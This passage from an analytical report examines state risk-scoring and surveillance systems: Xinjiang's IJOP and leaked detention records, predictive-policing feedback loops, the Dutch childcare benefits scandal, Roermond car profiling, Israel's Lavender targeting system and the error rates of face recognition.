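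The official's answers go back to the IJOP. They often contain details of other people, since some forms ask for relatives' names and identity numbers, bank accounts, contacts abroad and the messaging apps on a phone. An investigation that clears one person can therefore supply the data for flagging another. The app also records where officials are when they submit a form and scores them on how well they complete their tasks, so a supervisor can see who is neglecting the work.

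A flag can keep restricting someone after the police release them. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a detention centre. A week after his release, he set off an orange alarm as he entered a shopping mall, and the police advised him to avoid public places. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) recounts that Vera Zhou, a Hui student and former camp detainee, set off a similar alarm in 2019. Outside her own police precinct, she usually pretended to have forgotten her identity card and acted like a rich Han student, which worked until she put the card on a scanner.

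### What the app's code could reveal

Outsiders know these details because Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had it reverse engineered to find out how it worked. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, did the technical work on a version dated 20 November 2017. The researchers rebuilt many of the app's screens and read the code where they could not. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots.

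The researchers had no username or password, so they never logged in, connected to the IJOP's servers or saw a real person's file. Their work is a good guide to what officials had to do on the platform, but a much poorer one to how the central system decided whom to flag, because they did not have its thresholds or data. The first edition of their report also wrongly said that the app used face recognition from Megvii's Face++. After Megvii objected, Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Face++ code did not work and corrected the report.

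The app's code listed 36 "person types" for special attention, including people who had stopped using smartphones, people who did not socialise with their neighbours, and people who had "collected money or materials for mosques with enthusiasm". The app also listed 51 network tools as suspicious, mostly foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, along with virtual private networks, which hide what a user does online. Using these tools is not a crime under Chinese law. Some entries concerned violence or militancy, such as families of people who had blown themselves up, but most had no clear connection with terrorism.

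Much of the visible logic consisted of simple if-then rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the registered owner. Human Rights Watch concluded that the IJOP might be less sophisticated than the government advertised, though it could not tell whether the central system used more complex methods. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, instead described the platform to ICIJ as a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment with machine learning. The code is better evidence than his description because it shows actual rules, and nobody has published comparable evidence of a learning program inside the IJOP. The cameras that supply it probably do use machine learning, but fixed rules are enough to produce huge numbers of flags, as the five rules in West Bengal did.

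### One week in June 2017

In 2019 ICIJ published the China Cables, a set of secret documents that had reached it through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. Four of the documents are June 2017 bulletins about the IJOP. One, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), reports what officials did with the people the IJOP flagged in southern Xinjiang in one week.

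Between 19 and 25 June the platform sent four prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant the camps, and criminally detained another 706. They put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained". These figures do not account for the remaining 419 people.

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | Could not be detained | Locked up, as a share of the rest |
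|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 0 | 4,156 | 92% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 237 | 99% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 825 | 46% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 290 | 66% |
| All four, as stated | 24,412 | 15,683 | 706 | 5,508 | 87% |

The numbers of people flagged in each prefecture add up to 200 more than the stated total, so at least one figure is wrong, but an error of that size would not change the pattern.

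If the 5,508 were all people whom officials failed to locate, then officials reached 18,904 of those flagged and detained 16,389, or 87 percent. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the police presumably knew where to find some of the 5,508. According to the bulletin, many of the missing had moved away, died or used other people's papers, but it also describes public officials and university students as "difficult to handle". Even if officials reached everyone flagged, they detained 67 percent.

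This leaves little room for a review in which officials weighed the evidence and let people go. The bulletin has no category for people they cleared. Officials sent everyone within reach to a camp or a cell or put them under surveillance, except for the 419. Besides choosing names, the platform attached tags to each person, and officials were to decide between criminal detention, training, interrogation and monitoring according to those tags and how harmful they were. They were to treat people more harshly if they had many tags or belonged to a group whose members did.

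Differences between prefectures suggest that officials still had some discretion. Officials in Hotan locked up nearly everyone they could reach, while those in Kizilsu locked up fewer than half. The platform may have attached worse tags to people in Hotan, but local leaders there may also have been more willing to detain people. Their superiors wanted more severity everywhere. Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, wrote an instruction on the bulletin to "increase the intensity of examinations", and the bulletin's text describes people who were hard to check as "risks within risks".

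Officials who doubted a flag had good reasons to keep quiet. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and that the people the IJOP listed were "absolutely correct" targets. But the software was unreliable. Leaked emails describe engineers rushing to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people whom it had classed as high-risk. The system could also flag officers themselves. Liu Yuliang, a civil servant, helped arrest a young policeman whom the system had flagged after he had sent many others to the camps.

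Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) includes a 2019 interview with an official who carried out the checks. At first, the official said, police detained anyone whom the evaluators marked as suspicious. Then quotas for arrests arrived, and officials filled them with drunks, people who argued with neighbours and people who seemed lazy. Later, the official and colleagues rarely marked anyone. If the system had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they entered that and left. Detention seems to have depended less on what a check found than on how many arrests the leadership wanted at the time.

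Another bulletin, dated 29 June 2017, is about Zapya, an app for sharing files between nearby phones without an internet connection. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the IJOP had found 1,869,100 Uyghur users in Xinjiang, of whom 32 had joined terrorist organisations. Flagging every user to find those 32 would have produced about 58,000 false positives for each of them. The bulletin nevertheless told local officials to screen the users.

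China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Mulvenon found that they matched the templates of other classified Chinese papers exactly. According to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*, two people who had seen Zhu's signature before were certain that this one was his. OHCHR judged some documents from this and other leaks highly likely to be authentic, but never based a finding on a leaked document alone.

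### Two thousand detainees from Aksu

Individual reasons for detention appear in a spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees", which an anonymous source in Xinjiang sent to Radio Free Asia in late 2018. It names more than 2,000 people whom officials in one part of Aksu prefecture detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 immediate relatives. Researchers found accounts on the messaging service WeChat for 14 of 27 Chinese phone numbers on the list, and most of these accounts appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu.

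They also called a foreign number on the list and reached the sister of a detainee they call Ms. T. The IJOP had flagged Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from this number in March 2017. The entry recorded how long the calls lasted, to the second.

Most people were on the list because they had a relationship with, communicated with, travelled with or stayed with someone the authorities distrusted. Others had studied the Quran without permission, worn a veil, had more children than allowed, used Zapya or repeatedly switched off a phone. The authorities detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s, another for not paying rent on his land, and a third because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated". A few entries give the reason as "born after the 1980s".

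Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about a tenth of the detainees. In four-fifths of those cases, the detainee was merely related to someone who had shared banned material or whom police had detained on those grounds. The remaining 40 or so people, roughly 2 percent of the list, had supposedly downloaded or shared such material themselves. The list contains no accusation that anyone detained on terrorism or extremism grounds had committed or planned violence.

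The list also indicates that either the IJOP or the officials who acted on its flags treated Uyghurs differently. Most of the behaviour the app covers has nothing to do with ethnicity or religion, and the platform collects data on Han residents too. But Human Rights Watch is confident that all of the detainees on the list are Uyghurs, who make up 80 percent of the population in the area it appears to come from. If officials had applied the rules evenly, and people of every group had broken them equally often, around 400 of the detainees would have belonged to other groups.

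The risk scores that Kang describes are one way this could have happened. Administrators questioned people and classed them as high, medium or low risk, often using a score out of 100. They deducted points for factors such as growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. Kang does not say how many points they deducted for each factor. If it was 10, a 30-year-old Uyghur would start with 80 points and a Han of the same age with 90. If anyone below 70 counted as high-risk, the Uyghur would reach that level after two more deductions and the Han after three. A rule about foreign phone calls that named no ethnic group would then lead to Uyghurs being detained more often. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it targets no particular ethnicity, but deducting points for being Uyghur contradicts that claim.

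Over time officials found other uses for the data, so it could also affect people who were never flagged for detention. According to government reports, they used it to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes. In Turpan they used it to choose politically reliable people for "labour transfer", a scheme that sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion.

### Tibet and Ningxia

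Other regions have bought similar systems. According to a January 2020 procurement document, CETC, the state-owned military contractor behind the IJOP, built a platform of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the police there use it.

*Weaponising Big Data* (2024), by the research group Turquoise Roof with Tibet Watch in London, examined procurement notices for the "Tibet Underworld Criminal Integrated Intelligence Application Platform", which brings data from several existing police systems in the Tibetan Autonomous Region into one central database. The platform officially targets gangsters, but Turquoise Roof says the police use it in a campaign that treats even moderate religious and cultural expression, social work and advocacy for the Tibetan language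 as crimes.

The researchers also tested the National Anti-Fraud Centre app. According to a refugee from Golog, a Tibetan area in Qinghai province, the authorities made people install it on their phones. The researchers ran the Android and Windows versions and observed what the programs did (dynamic analysis). They found that the data the app collects could serve purposes well beyond detecting fraud, and that the app connects with databases of the police's Criminal Investigation Bureau. Any anti-fraud app needs some access to calls and messages, but this one is more dangerous in Tibet because people cannot refuse it and the same police force investigates them for what they say about language and religion.

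The evidence from Tibet is thinner than the evidence from Xinjiang. Procurement notices show what a police force wanted to buy, and a test of an app shows what it can do, but neither shows how many Tibetans the police flagged or what happened to them, as Bulletin No. 14 does for southern Xinjiang. The two regions are more clearly linked by their broader policing methods. Chen Quanguo was party secretary in Tibet before he moved to Xinjiang, and he brought street-corner "convenience police stations" with him to Xinjiang.

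### The counter-terrorism defence

The Chinese government says its policies in Xinjiang are aimed at terrorism and separatism. In a March 2019 white paper, which OHCHR quotes, it reported that authorities there had arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices since 2014. It also says there have been no terrorist attacks since 2016. It presents the camps as vocational centres where people who had committed minor offences learned Mandarin, law and a trade. It told a UN committee that they were "schools by nature", and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated.

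Deadly attacks on civilians and reports of Uyghurs among fighters in Syria and Afghanistan would have led any government to look for the people responsible. But officials in southern Xinjiang sent more people to camps in one week of June 2017 than the whole region claimed to have arrested as terrorists in about five years. The UN office found that the official signs of extremism, which included a big beard on a young man and suddenly giving up alcohol, did not appear to be based on evidence linking them to violence. Former detainees told the office they had no choice about going to the centres and no access to a lawyer. The lack of attacks since 2016 does not show that the flags were accurate, because detaining a million people might prevent some attacks even if the police chose them at random.

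OHCHR's assessment, published on 31 August 2022, drew on official documents, leaked files and 40 interviews, 26 of them with people who said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang since 2016. It found large-scale arbitrary detention at least between 2017 and 2019, and credible allegations of torture. It also found that the surveillance of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities was likely to be discriminatory "in intent and/or effect". It concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". China formally opposed the report's release in a note reproduced in The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position on the "OHCHR Assessment"* (2022).

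Human Rights Watch says outright that these events are crimes against humanity, a category that includes persecution. The evidence closely fits the definition of persecution. Officials imprisoned vast numbers of people without trial, often for ordinary religious practice, and in Aksu they seem to have chosen only Uyghurs. A defendant would have trouble explaining why a score counted ethnicity itself as a risk. But China has not joined the International Criminal Court and can veto a referral by the UN Security Council, so a trial at the court is very unlikely.

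### The dispute over genocide

Genocide is harder to establish because it requires an intent to destroy the group. The best-known finding comes from the Uyghur Tribunal (2021), an unofficial panel in London chaired by the British lawyer Geoffrey Nice. The Conversation's *How an independent tribunal came to rule that China is guilty* explains that the panel began work after a request from the president of the World Uyghur Congress, an advocacy group, and that its verdict is not binding. The tribunal found no evidence of organised mass killings and rejected comparisons with the Holocaust, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *China guilty of genocide against Uyghurs* (2021). But it was satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that China had committed genocide through "measures to prevent births". The Canadian and British parliaments had voted to use the word earlier that year, but OHCHR did not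 use it in its conclusions.

The argument for genocide therefore depends heavily on births. According to official figures in the UN assessment, Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.88 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019, with the steepest fall in mostly Uyghur areas. In 2018 doctors in Xinjiang performed 243 sterilisations per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 32 in China as a whole. Some women told the UN office that officials had forced them to have abortions or be fitted with contraceptive devices. The government attributes the lower birth rate to urbanisation and modern life, but these rarely halve a birth rate in two years, and the UN office thought coercion was a likely cause.

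Police data played a part in detentions in Xinjiang. Having too many children was a reason for detention on two leaked lists, one from Aksu and one from Karakax county in Hotan, and was among the most common reasons on the Karakax list.

Why officials wanted fewer births remains in dispute. If they meant a substantial part of the Uyghur people to die out, the policy was genocide. If they instead saw large families as a sign of religious extremism and wanted a population that was easier to control, forced sterilisation could be a crime against humanity, but not genocide. The government can point out that the limit on children has been the same for Han and Uyghurs since 2017, but that is little evidence of how harshly officials enforced it on each group. It can also point out that the Uyghur population grew from 10 million to 11.6 million between 2010 and 2020, but most of that decade came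 before the birth rate collapsed. The published evidence supports a finding of persecution much more firmly than one of genocide.

### From camps to prisons

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reviewed the campaign ten years after Chen's appointment. Some of the camps appear to have closed, but hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims are still in prison. It found that mass surveillance and travel restrictions continue, and that many Uyghurs abroad cannot contact their families. It also cites a May 2026 Financial Times analysis that found Xinjiang appears to have more prison capacity per person than anywhere else in the world.

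Imprisonment had increased while the camps were still filling. Courts in Xinjiang sentenced 30,595 people in 2016 and 99,326 in 2017, according to figures from prosecutors that OHCHR collected. The number sentenced to more than five years in prison, life imprisonment or death rose from 8,136 to 86,655. Under Bulletin No. 14, police were to store data on suspects' behaviour and relationships and turn it into a "chain of evidence" for prosecutors and courts. Information that led police to flag someone could therefore later support a long sentence.

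Much less is known about how the IJOP works today. The app dates from 2017 and the Aksu list from 2018, and the review of August 2026 gives no recent count of flags. China still heavily restricts foreign investigators' access to Xinjiang, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026). In February 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, regretted that China had not followed up on his office's recommendations. His office has published no substantive update on its monitoring of the region since 2022.

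## Risk scores for policing, welfare and air strikes

Administrators in Xinjiang deducted points from Uyghurs' scores because of their ethnicity. A risk score can also single out a minority without using ethnicity as an input, and the people who build it may never notice.

### How a risk score is made

Welfare offices, police forces and armies build these scores much as developers build other classifiers, from labelled past cases such as correct and incorrect benefit claims. They choose features that might distinguish the two kinds of case, such as income, address or number of children, and give each feature a weight in points. Staff can set the weights by hand, or a program can find the ones that best reproduce the labels. Everyone whose total reaches a cut-off goes on a list for staff to act on.

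Suppose a benefits office scores 10,000 families, of whom 1,000 belong to a minority. It uses only the three features below and puts any family with at least 5 points on the list.

| Feature | Points | Minority families with it | Other families with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the harbour district | 3 | 60% | 10% |
| Has three or more children | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Corrected a form in the past year | 2 | 30% | 20% |

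To reach 5 points, a family must live in the harbour district and have at least one of the other two features. If the features occur independently within each group, 39 percent of minority families qualify but only 4 percent of the others. The list then contains 390 minority families and 360 others, so the minority makes up 10 percent of applicants but 52 percent of the list. Deleting the district would narrow the gap but not close it. If the office used only the other two features and set the cut-off at 4 points, the list would include 15 percent of minority families and 5 percent of the rest.

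The office's past cases record only the mistakes that inspectors found, so a higher count for the harbour may not mean that families there make more mistakes. Suppose that 10 percent of claims are wrong everywhere, and that inspectors used to check half the files from the harbour and a tenth of those from elsewhere. They would have found mistakes in 5 percent of all harbour files and 1 percent of the others. A program that counts unchecked files as correct would rate the harbour five times as risky. Using only the checked files would avoid this error if inspectors had picked them at random within each district.

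### When police find crime where they look

Police forces use risk scores to decide where to patrol or whom to watch, a practice researchers call predictive policing. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, distinguishes systems that score places from systems that score people. Both can create a feedback loop, in which police find more crime where the software sends them and the software then counts those finds as support for its scores.

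Early evidence for the loop came from simulations. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol, a popular American program, and found that it marked mostly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) explains how the resulting arrests become new training data and increase policing in the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) used a mathematical model to prove why police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

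Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. They have one patrol, which finds a crime on half the days it goes out. If the software always sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the totals after 100 days will be about 110 and 40, and the first district will look almost three times as dangerous. If the software instead divides patrol days in proportion to the records, the totals will be about 90 and 60. The first district will still have one and a half times as many recorded crimes as the second, even though actual crime is equal.

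Ensign and colleagues also found a correction that changes the program's input data but not the program itself. In essence, a crime that a patrol discovers should count for less if the software was likely to send police there. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they do not depend on patrols, but in the model they cannot remove it entirely without such a correction.

In a randomised field trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested between days when officers followed an algorithm's predictions and days when they followed maps drawn by police analysts. Two of the three researchers had helped found PredPol. Both the algorithm and the analysts relied on police records, so the trial suggests that the software was no worse than existing practice, which may itself have been biased.

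### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 percent for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a family can end up owing money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the Dutch tax authorities adopted in 2013 to find incorrect applications. Developers built the model from past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and part of it kept learning while in use. It gave points for several dozen factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch got higher scores.

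The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could not see what had raised the score. They also stopped a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family, before anyone had found a mistake.

Harsh rules, more than software, determined what happened next. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parents' own share, was enough for officials to end the benefit and reclaim everything already paid, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was over €3,000, they recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Poorer families owed the most because they had received the largest benefits. Some lost their homes, and many parents who asked what they had done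 wrong got no answer. The tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to continue pursuing fraud cases.

In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator reported that the authorities had also searched by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. According to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, investigators found that the authorities had illegally recorded whether Dutch applicants held a second nationality.

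The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed every application for 2014 and 2018 to measure the effect. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reported that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks and similar measures. The gap was larger for some forms of enforcement.

The Dutch government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because a model that adds points for not being Dutch uses nationality even if it treats Ghanaians and Germans alike. Foreigners' applications do contain one more thing that can be wrong, because foreigners can claim only if they live in the country legally. That would be a better defence, but officials could have checked residence permits directly without also treating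 foreigners' childcare invoices as more suspicious.

Amnesty International is right not to blame the model for all the harm, because the repayment rules would have ruined families however officials had selected them. The score made this more likely to happen to foreigners. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 that the government had acted illegally and that politicians and the press had created hype about fraud. The inquiry also warned that the same thing could happen again.

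### Paying the parents back

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised compensation. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the state secretary responsible told the lower house of parliament that the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025. After a full assessment they received about €40,400 on average, and some 60 percent got the minimum of €30,000. The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion, about a quarter of it for this basic compensation.

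There have also been many mistakes in the redress process. Of the parents eventually recognised, 14,805, or roughly a third, were initially turned away. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. Judges had set the agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them, or 79 percent.

In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, concluded that fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. The same month, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The state secretary, Sandra Palmen, rejected NRC's claim in a July letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that postal records show only that officials sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. She said that only a complete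 reassessment could establish who was wrongly recognised, and she refused to put parents through one. By then more than 20,000 parents had claimed further damages, and she still aimed to compensate everyone by the end of 2027.

Compensation has not ended the practice. A Dutch court stopped another welfare profiling system in 2020. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) found that the government had also used a discriminatory algorithm at DUO, the student finance agency. According to NL Times, a commission called in May 2026 for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

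### Suspicious cars in Roermond

Roermond is a Dutch city of about 58,000 people near the German border, with an outlet centre that helps draw 10 to 14 million visitors a year. In 2019 the police began scoring cars on the roads into the city to detect what they call "mobile banditry", or theft by travelling gangs, especially shoplifting and pickpocketing.

Cameras read each car's number plate and recognised its make, model and colour. The police kept the exact criteria and weights secret, but Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) inferred some likely criteria from interviews and published articles. These included carrying several people, driving from Germany towards the shopping centre, being a small white German rental car, and having a link to an earlier crime. In 2018 the police said that a Romanian plate would also add points. They later said that Eastern European thieves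 mostly drove cars with German plates, and considered dropping the rule.

A high score produced a "hit", which went to patrol officers. They could ignore it or stop the car under the road traffic law, which lets police check a licence without suspecting a crime. Officers often asked to look in the boot as well, and most drivers did not know they could refuse.

Amnesty International objects first to the project's choice of target. Between 2010 and 2014, police suspected 1,854 people of shoplifting or pickpocketing in Roermond, of whom 1,106 were Dutch. Only 313, or 17 percent, fitted the police definition of mobile banditry, which excluded Dutch nationals. The police study behind the project also linked such crime to Roma, although Dutch police do not record suspects' ethnicity. The study relied partly on a claim by Bulgarian and Romanian police that Roma commit 90 percent of pickpocketing.

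In a December 2020 reply on Officiële bekendmakingen, the official publications site, the government denied discrimination. It said that travelling gangs, whose members came mainly from Britain, Romania and Bulgaria, committed about a third of these crimes in the city. The profile included the number plate's country of origin but not ethnicity. Country of origin could not produce a hit alone, and a public prosecutor had approved its use. Only about one in a thousand recorded car journeys led to a hit.

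In *Reactie Amnesty International op kabinetsreactie rapport ‘We Sense Trouble’*, a reply to parliament, Oudshoorn (2021) points out that the police figures do not show that the gangs' share of crime is higher than their share of suspects. It may well be higher, since a professional thief can steal far more than an amateur. Oudshoorn, who directed Amnesty's Dutch branch, also argues that any factor in a score can be decisive. She is right about the arithmetic. In the invented benefits office, only families in the harbour district could get onto the list, even though living there was never enough by itself.

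The government took a 2018 Supreme Court ruling to mean that nationality must not be the only reason for stopping a car. But according to Oudshoorn, the court held that picking out cars with Eastern European plates was indirect discrimination unless special circumstances justified it. She adds that the case was about one officer's decision, and that the court did not approve automated scoring that mixes nationality with other factors. The minister had told parliament in October 2020 that algorithms may not use nationality as a risk factor, and that police should not use number plates to get around the ban.

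Both sides agree that a feedback loop was possible, but they disagree on whether the police had prevented it. The government said that when a stop turned up nothing suspicious, police put the car on a "white list" so that officers would not stop it again. The project's steering group then told Oudshoorn that officers decided for themselves what to record, with no criteria for when a stop had been unjustified. An innocent driver could therefore still end up in a police database in connection with mobile banditry.

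There is little sign that the project caught thieves. Police made 20 stops in the last quarter of 2019, and only 10 of the cars had been correctly selected under the profile. It is unclear how many stops led to a prosecution. The government conceded that police needed to follow up more hits before anyone could judge the project. It was practically idle in 2020 because of the pandemic and ended that October, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021).

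### Lavender in Gaza

Armies can use the same method to choose whom to kill. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The article, published in +972 Magazine and on its Hebrew partner site, Local Call, drew on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims.

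According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. Sania and colleagues, drawing on published reports, say these characteristics included changing phones and addresses every few months, which many civilians do in a war. The training data included some civil defence workers. If developers labelled them as militants, the program would have learned to give higher scores to people who live and communicate like rescuers.

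The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at one point. They said the army approved its lists for general use early in the war, despite knowing that about 10 percent of the marks were errors. The officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes one officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was male. According to The Conversation's summary of the report, a related system called Where's Daddy? alerted the army when a marked man had returned home, often to his family.

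At 20 seconds each, ten analysts could have checked all 37,000 names in about 21 hours. West Bengal's officials took longer, but they had at most 36 seconds for each notice. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but not a male rescue worker.

The 10 percent must mean the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. Gaza has more than two million inhabitants, so a program that wrongly marked 10 percent of all civilians would have produced around 200,000 names. On the officers' figures, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked even by the army's standard. That standard may have been loose, since Lavender sometimes marked people with only a slight connection to militant groups, or none, according to the report.

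The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that, according to the military, the computer's output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. The military also says that analysts check each target against international law and its own rules. Nover noted in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

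It is therefore fairly certain that the system exists, but the score, the 37,000, the error rate and the 20 seconds all rest on anonymous testimony. The six officers had direct knowledge and took a risk by talking, though they may not have seen how every unit worked. Most of what they described is also compatible with the military's answer, because officers can treat a database as a target list if their commanders let them, and a brief glance at a name is still a human decision. Logs of how often analysts rejected a name, and how long they took, would settle much of the dispute, but the military holds them. Sania and colleagues report an unconfirmed claim that the army has since stopped using Lavender, partly because of international pressure.

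### Fighters or a people?

People disagree about whether Lavender belongs in the history of persecution. Palestinians are the great majority in Gaza, but the army that scored them belongs to another state, so they had no more say in the system than a minority would have had. According to +972 Magazine, the system's formal purpose was to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. The laws of war generally allow an army to attack enemy fighters. The 37,000 names were also less than 2 percent of Gaza's population, and a tool for finding Palestinians as such would probably have listed far more.

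The opposing argument is that the army applied its definition of a fighter so loosely that being a Palestinian man in Gaza was a large part of what made someone a target. The army scored nearly the whole population, used signs that fit displaced civilians, skipped serious checks and, in Abraham's account, had a permissive policy on civilian casualties. Someone who holds this view would ask whether Israel would have accepted a 10 percent error rate in a program that looked for armed men among its own Jewish citizens.

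These arguments partly address different legal questions. An attack can be unlawful because the army failed to distinguish civilians from fighters, or accepted too many civilian deaths, whatever it thought of the victims' ethnicity. Persecution also requires discriminatory intent. Recklessness towards Palestinian civilians could be evidence of such intent, especially alongside statements by commanders and conduct elsewhere in the war. But the published facts about Lavender are much stronger evidence of carelessness about who was a fighter than of an intention to kill people for being Palestinian.

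### What follows a flag

The Dutch and Israeli systems all ranked people by their resemblance to past cases, but the consequences differed enormously.

| | Childcare benefits | Roermond | Lavender, as its users described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a flag | Payments stopped, then an investigation | Possibly a police stop | Possibly an air strike |
| What the reviewer checked | The application, without the reasons for the score | The car and its occupants, with the reasons for the hit | Mostly whether the target was male |
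| Chance to object | Objections and courts, which failed for years | A court, if the driver knew about the profile | None before the strike |

Accuracy explains little of this. Half of the Roermond stops did not fit the profile, compared with a reported tenth of the people Lavender marked, yet a wrongly stopped driver usually lost only a few minutes. The number of people wrongly flagged matters, but so do the harm each of them suffers and the chance that someone corrects the mistake before it does harm. Using nationality in Roermond was still wrong if it was discriminatory, and repeated stops can humiliate a whole community. A similar rule about cars did far more damage in Xinjiang, where people were sent to camps after the IJOP flagged them.

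The harm also depends on whether officials check a score before acting on it. If the Dutch tax authorities had kept paying benefits until an investigator found a real mistake, and had then reclaimed only the amount in error, the same biased score would have meant extra paperwork for foreign parents instead of the loss of their homes. Appeals could then have corrected most of the remaining errors. An army cannot undo a strike, so every safeguard has to work beforehand, when the person on the list does not know there is anything to contest.

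## Finding and following people with face recognition

An army or police force with a list of names still has to find the people on it. In Gaza, according to published reports, a second system alerted the army when a man Lavender had marked returned home. Face search can be used more generally, because it can identify people wherever there is a camera. Unlike the cameras that label passers-by as Uyghur, it does not infer ethnicity, though the record it finds may include the person's ethnicity.

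### From a camera to an arrest

Suppose a street camera films a woman outside a bus station. A program finds her face in the picture, then crops and straightens it. A neural network trained on many labelled photographs converts the cropped face into a list of numbers called a template. Two pictures of the same person should give similar templates. The computer then scores how similar the woman's template is to each one in the police database.

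The results an officer sees next depend on how the police have set up the search. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from developers around the world, describes two set-ups. One returns only records that score above a threshold chosen by the system's owner. The other returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight with the highest scores, however low those are. If the woman is not in the database, a high threshold will usually produce no result, but a fixed list will always contain eight other people. Investigators can also lower the threshold until a name appears. Grother's outline of a search with Clearview AI, an American face search company, includes an optional second attempt at a lower threshold if the first returns nothing.

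An officer then compares the pictures and decides whether to act. This is a weak safeguard, because the program has already picked out the people who look most like the woman. According to Grother, software is now far better than humans at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the humans are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at members of an unfamiliar group, as a policeman on a street may be. Humans may still do better with people they know well, and at ruling out a match because of a small feature that appears in only one picture.

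Officers can also ignore clear evidence that a match is wrong. American police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking after a wrong match. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition in the United States by March 2026. The true number is probably higher, since an innocent person may never learn that a face search led to their arrest.

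### Small error rates in large databases

A program's false match rate is how often it accepts pictures of two different people as the same person. Even a tiny rate adds up when a search compares one face with thousands of others. If f is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the database, the chance that a search for someone who is not in it returns at least one wrong match is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

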